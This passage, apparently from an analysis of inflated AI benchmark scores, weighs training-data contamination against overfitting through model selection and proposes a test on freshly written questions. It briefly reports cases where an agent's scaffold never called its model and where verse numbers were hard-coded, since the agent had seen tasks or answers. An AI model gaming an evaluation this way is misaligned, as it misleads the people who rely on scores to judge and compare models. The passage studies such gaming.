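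The evidence for the second view is stronger where the inflation is large. In the most extreme cases, such as the scaffold that never called its model and the hard-coded verse numbers, an agent had seen the tasks or the answers. Choosing by score alone seems to inflate scores less, by under a point in the prompt searches and perhaps by a few points on a test as small as GPQA Diamond. But a few points may decide which of two leading models ranks first.

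A lab could find out how much each cause contributes to its own scores by testing both its released and rejected versions on new questions written by the same authors. If the training data contained the old questions, all versions trained on that data should do worse on the new ones. If the lab overfitted by choosing which versions to release, the scores of the released versions should drop more than those of the rejected ones.
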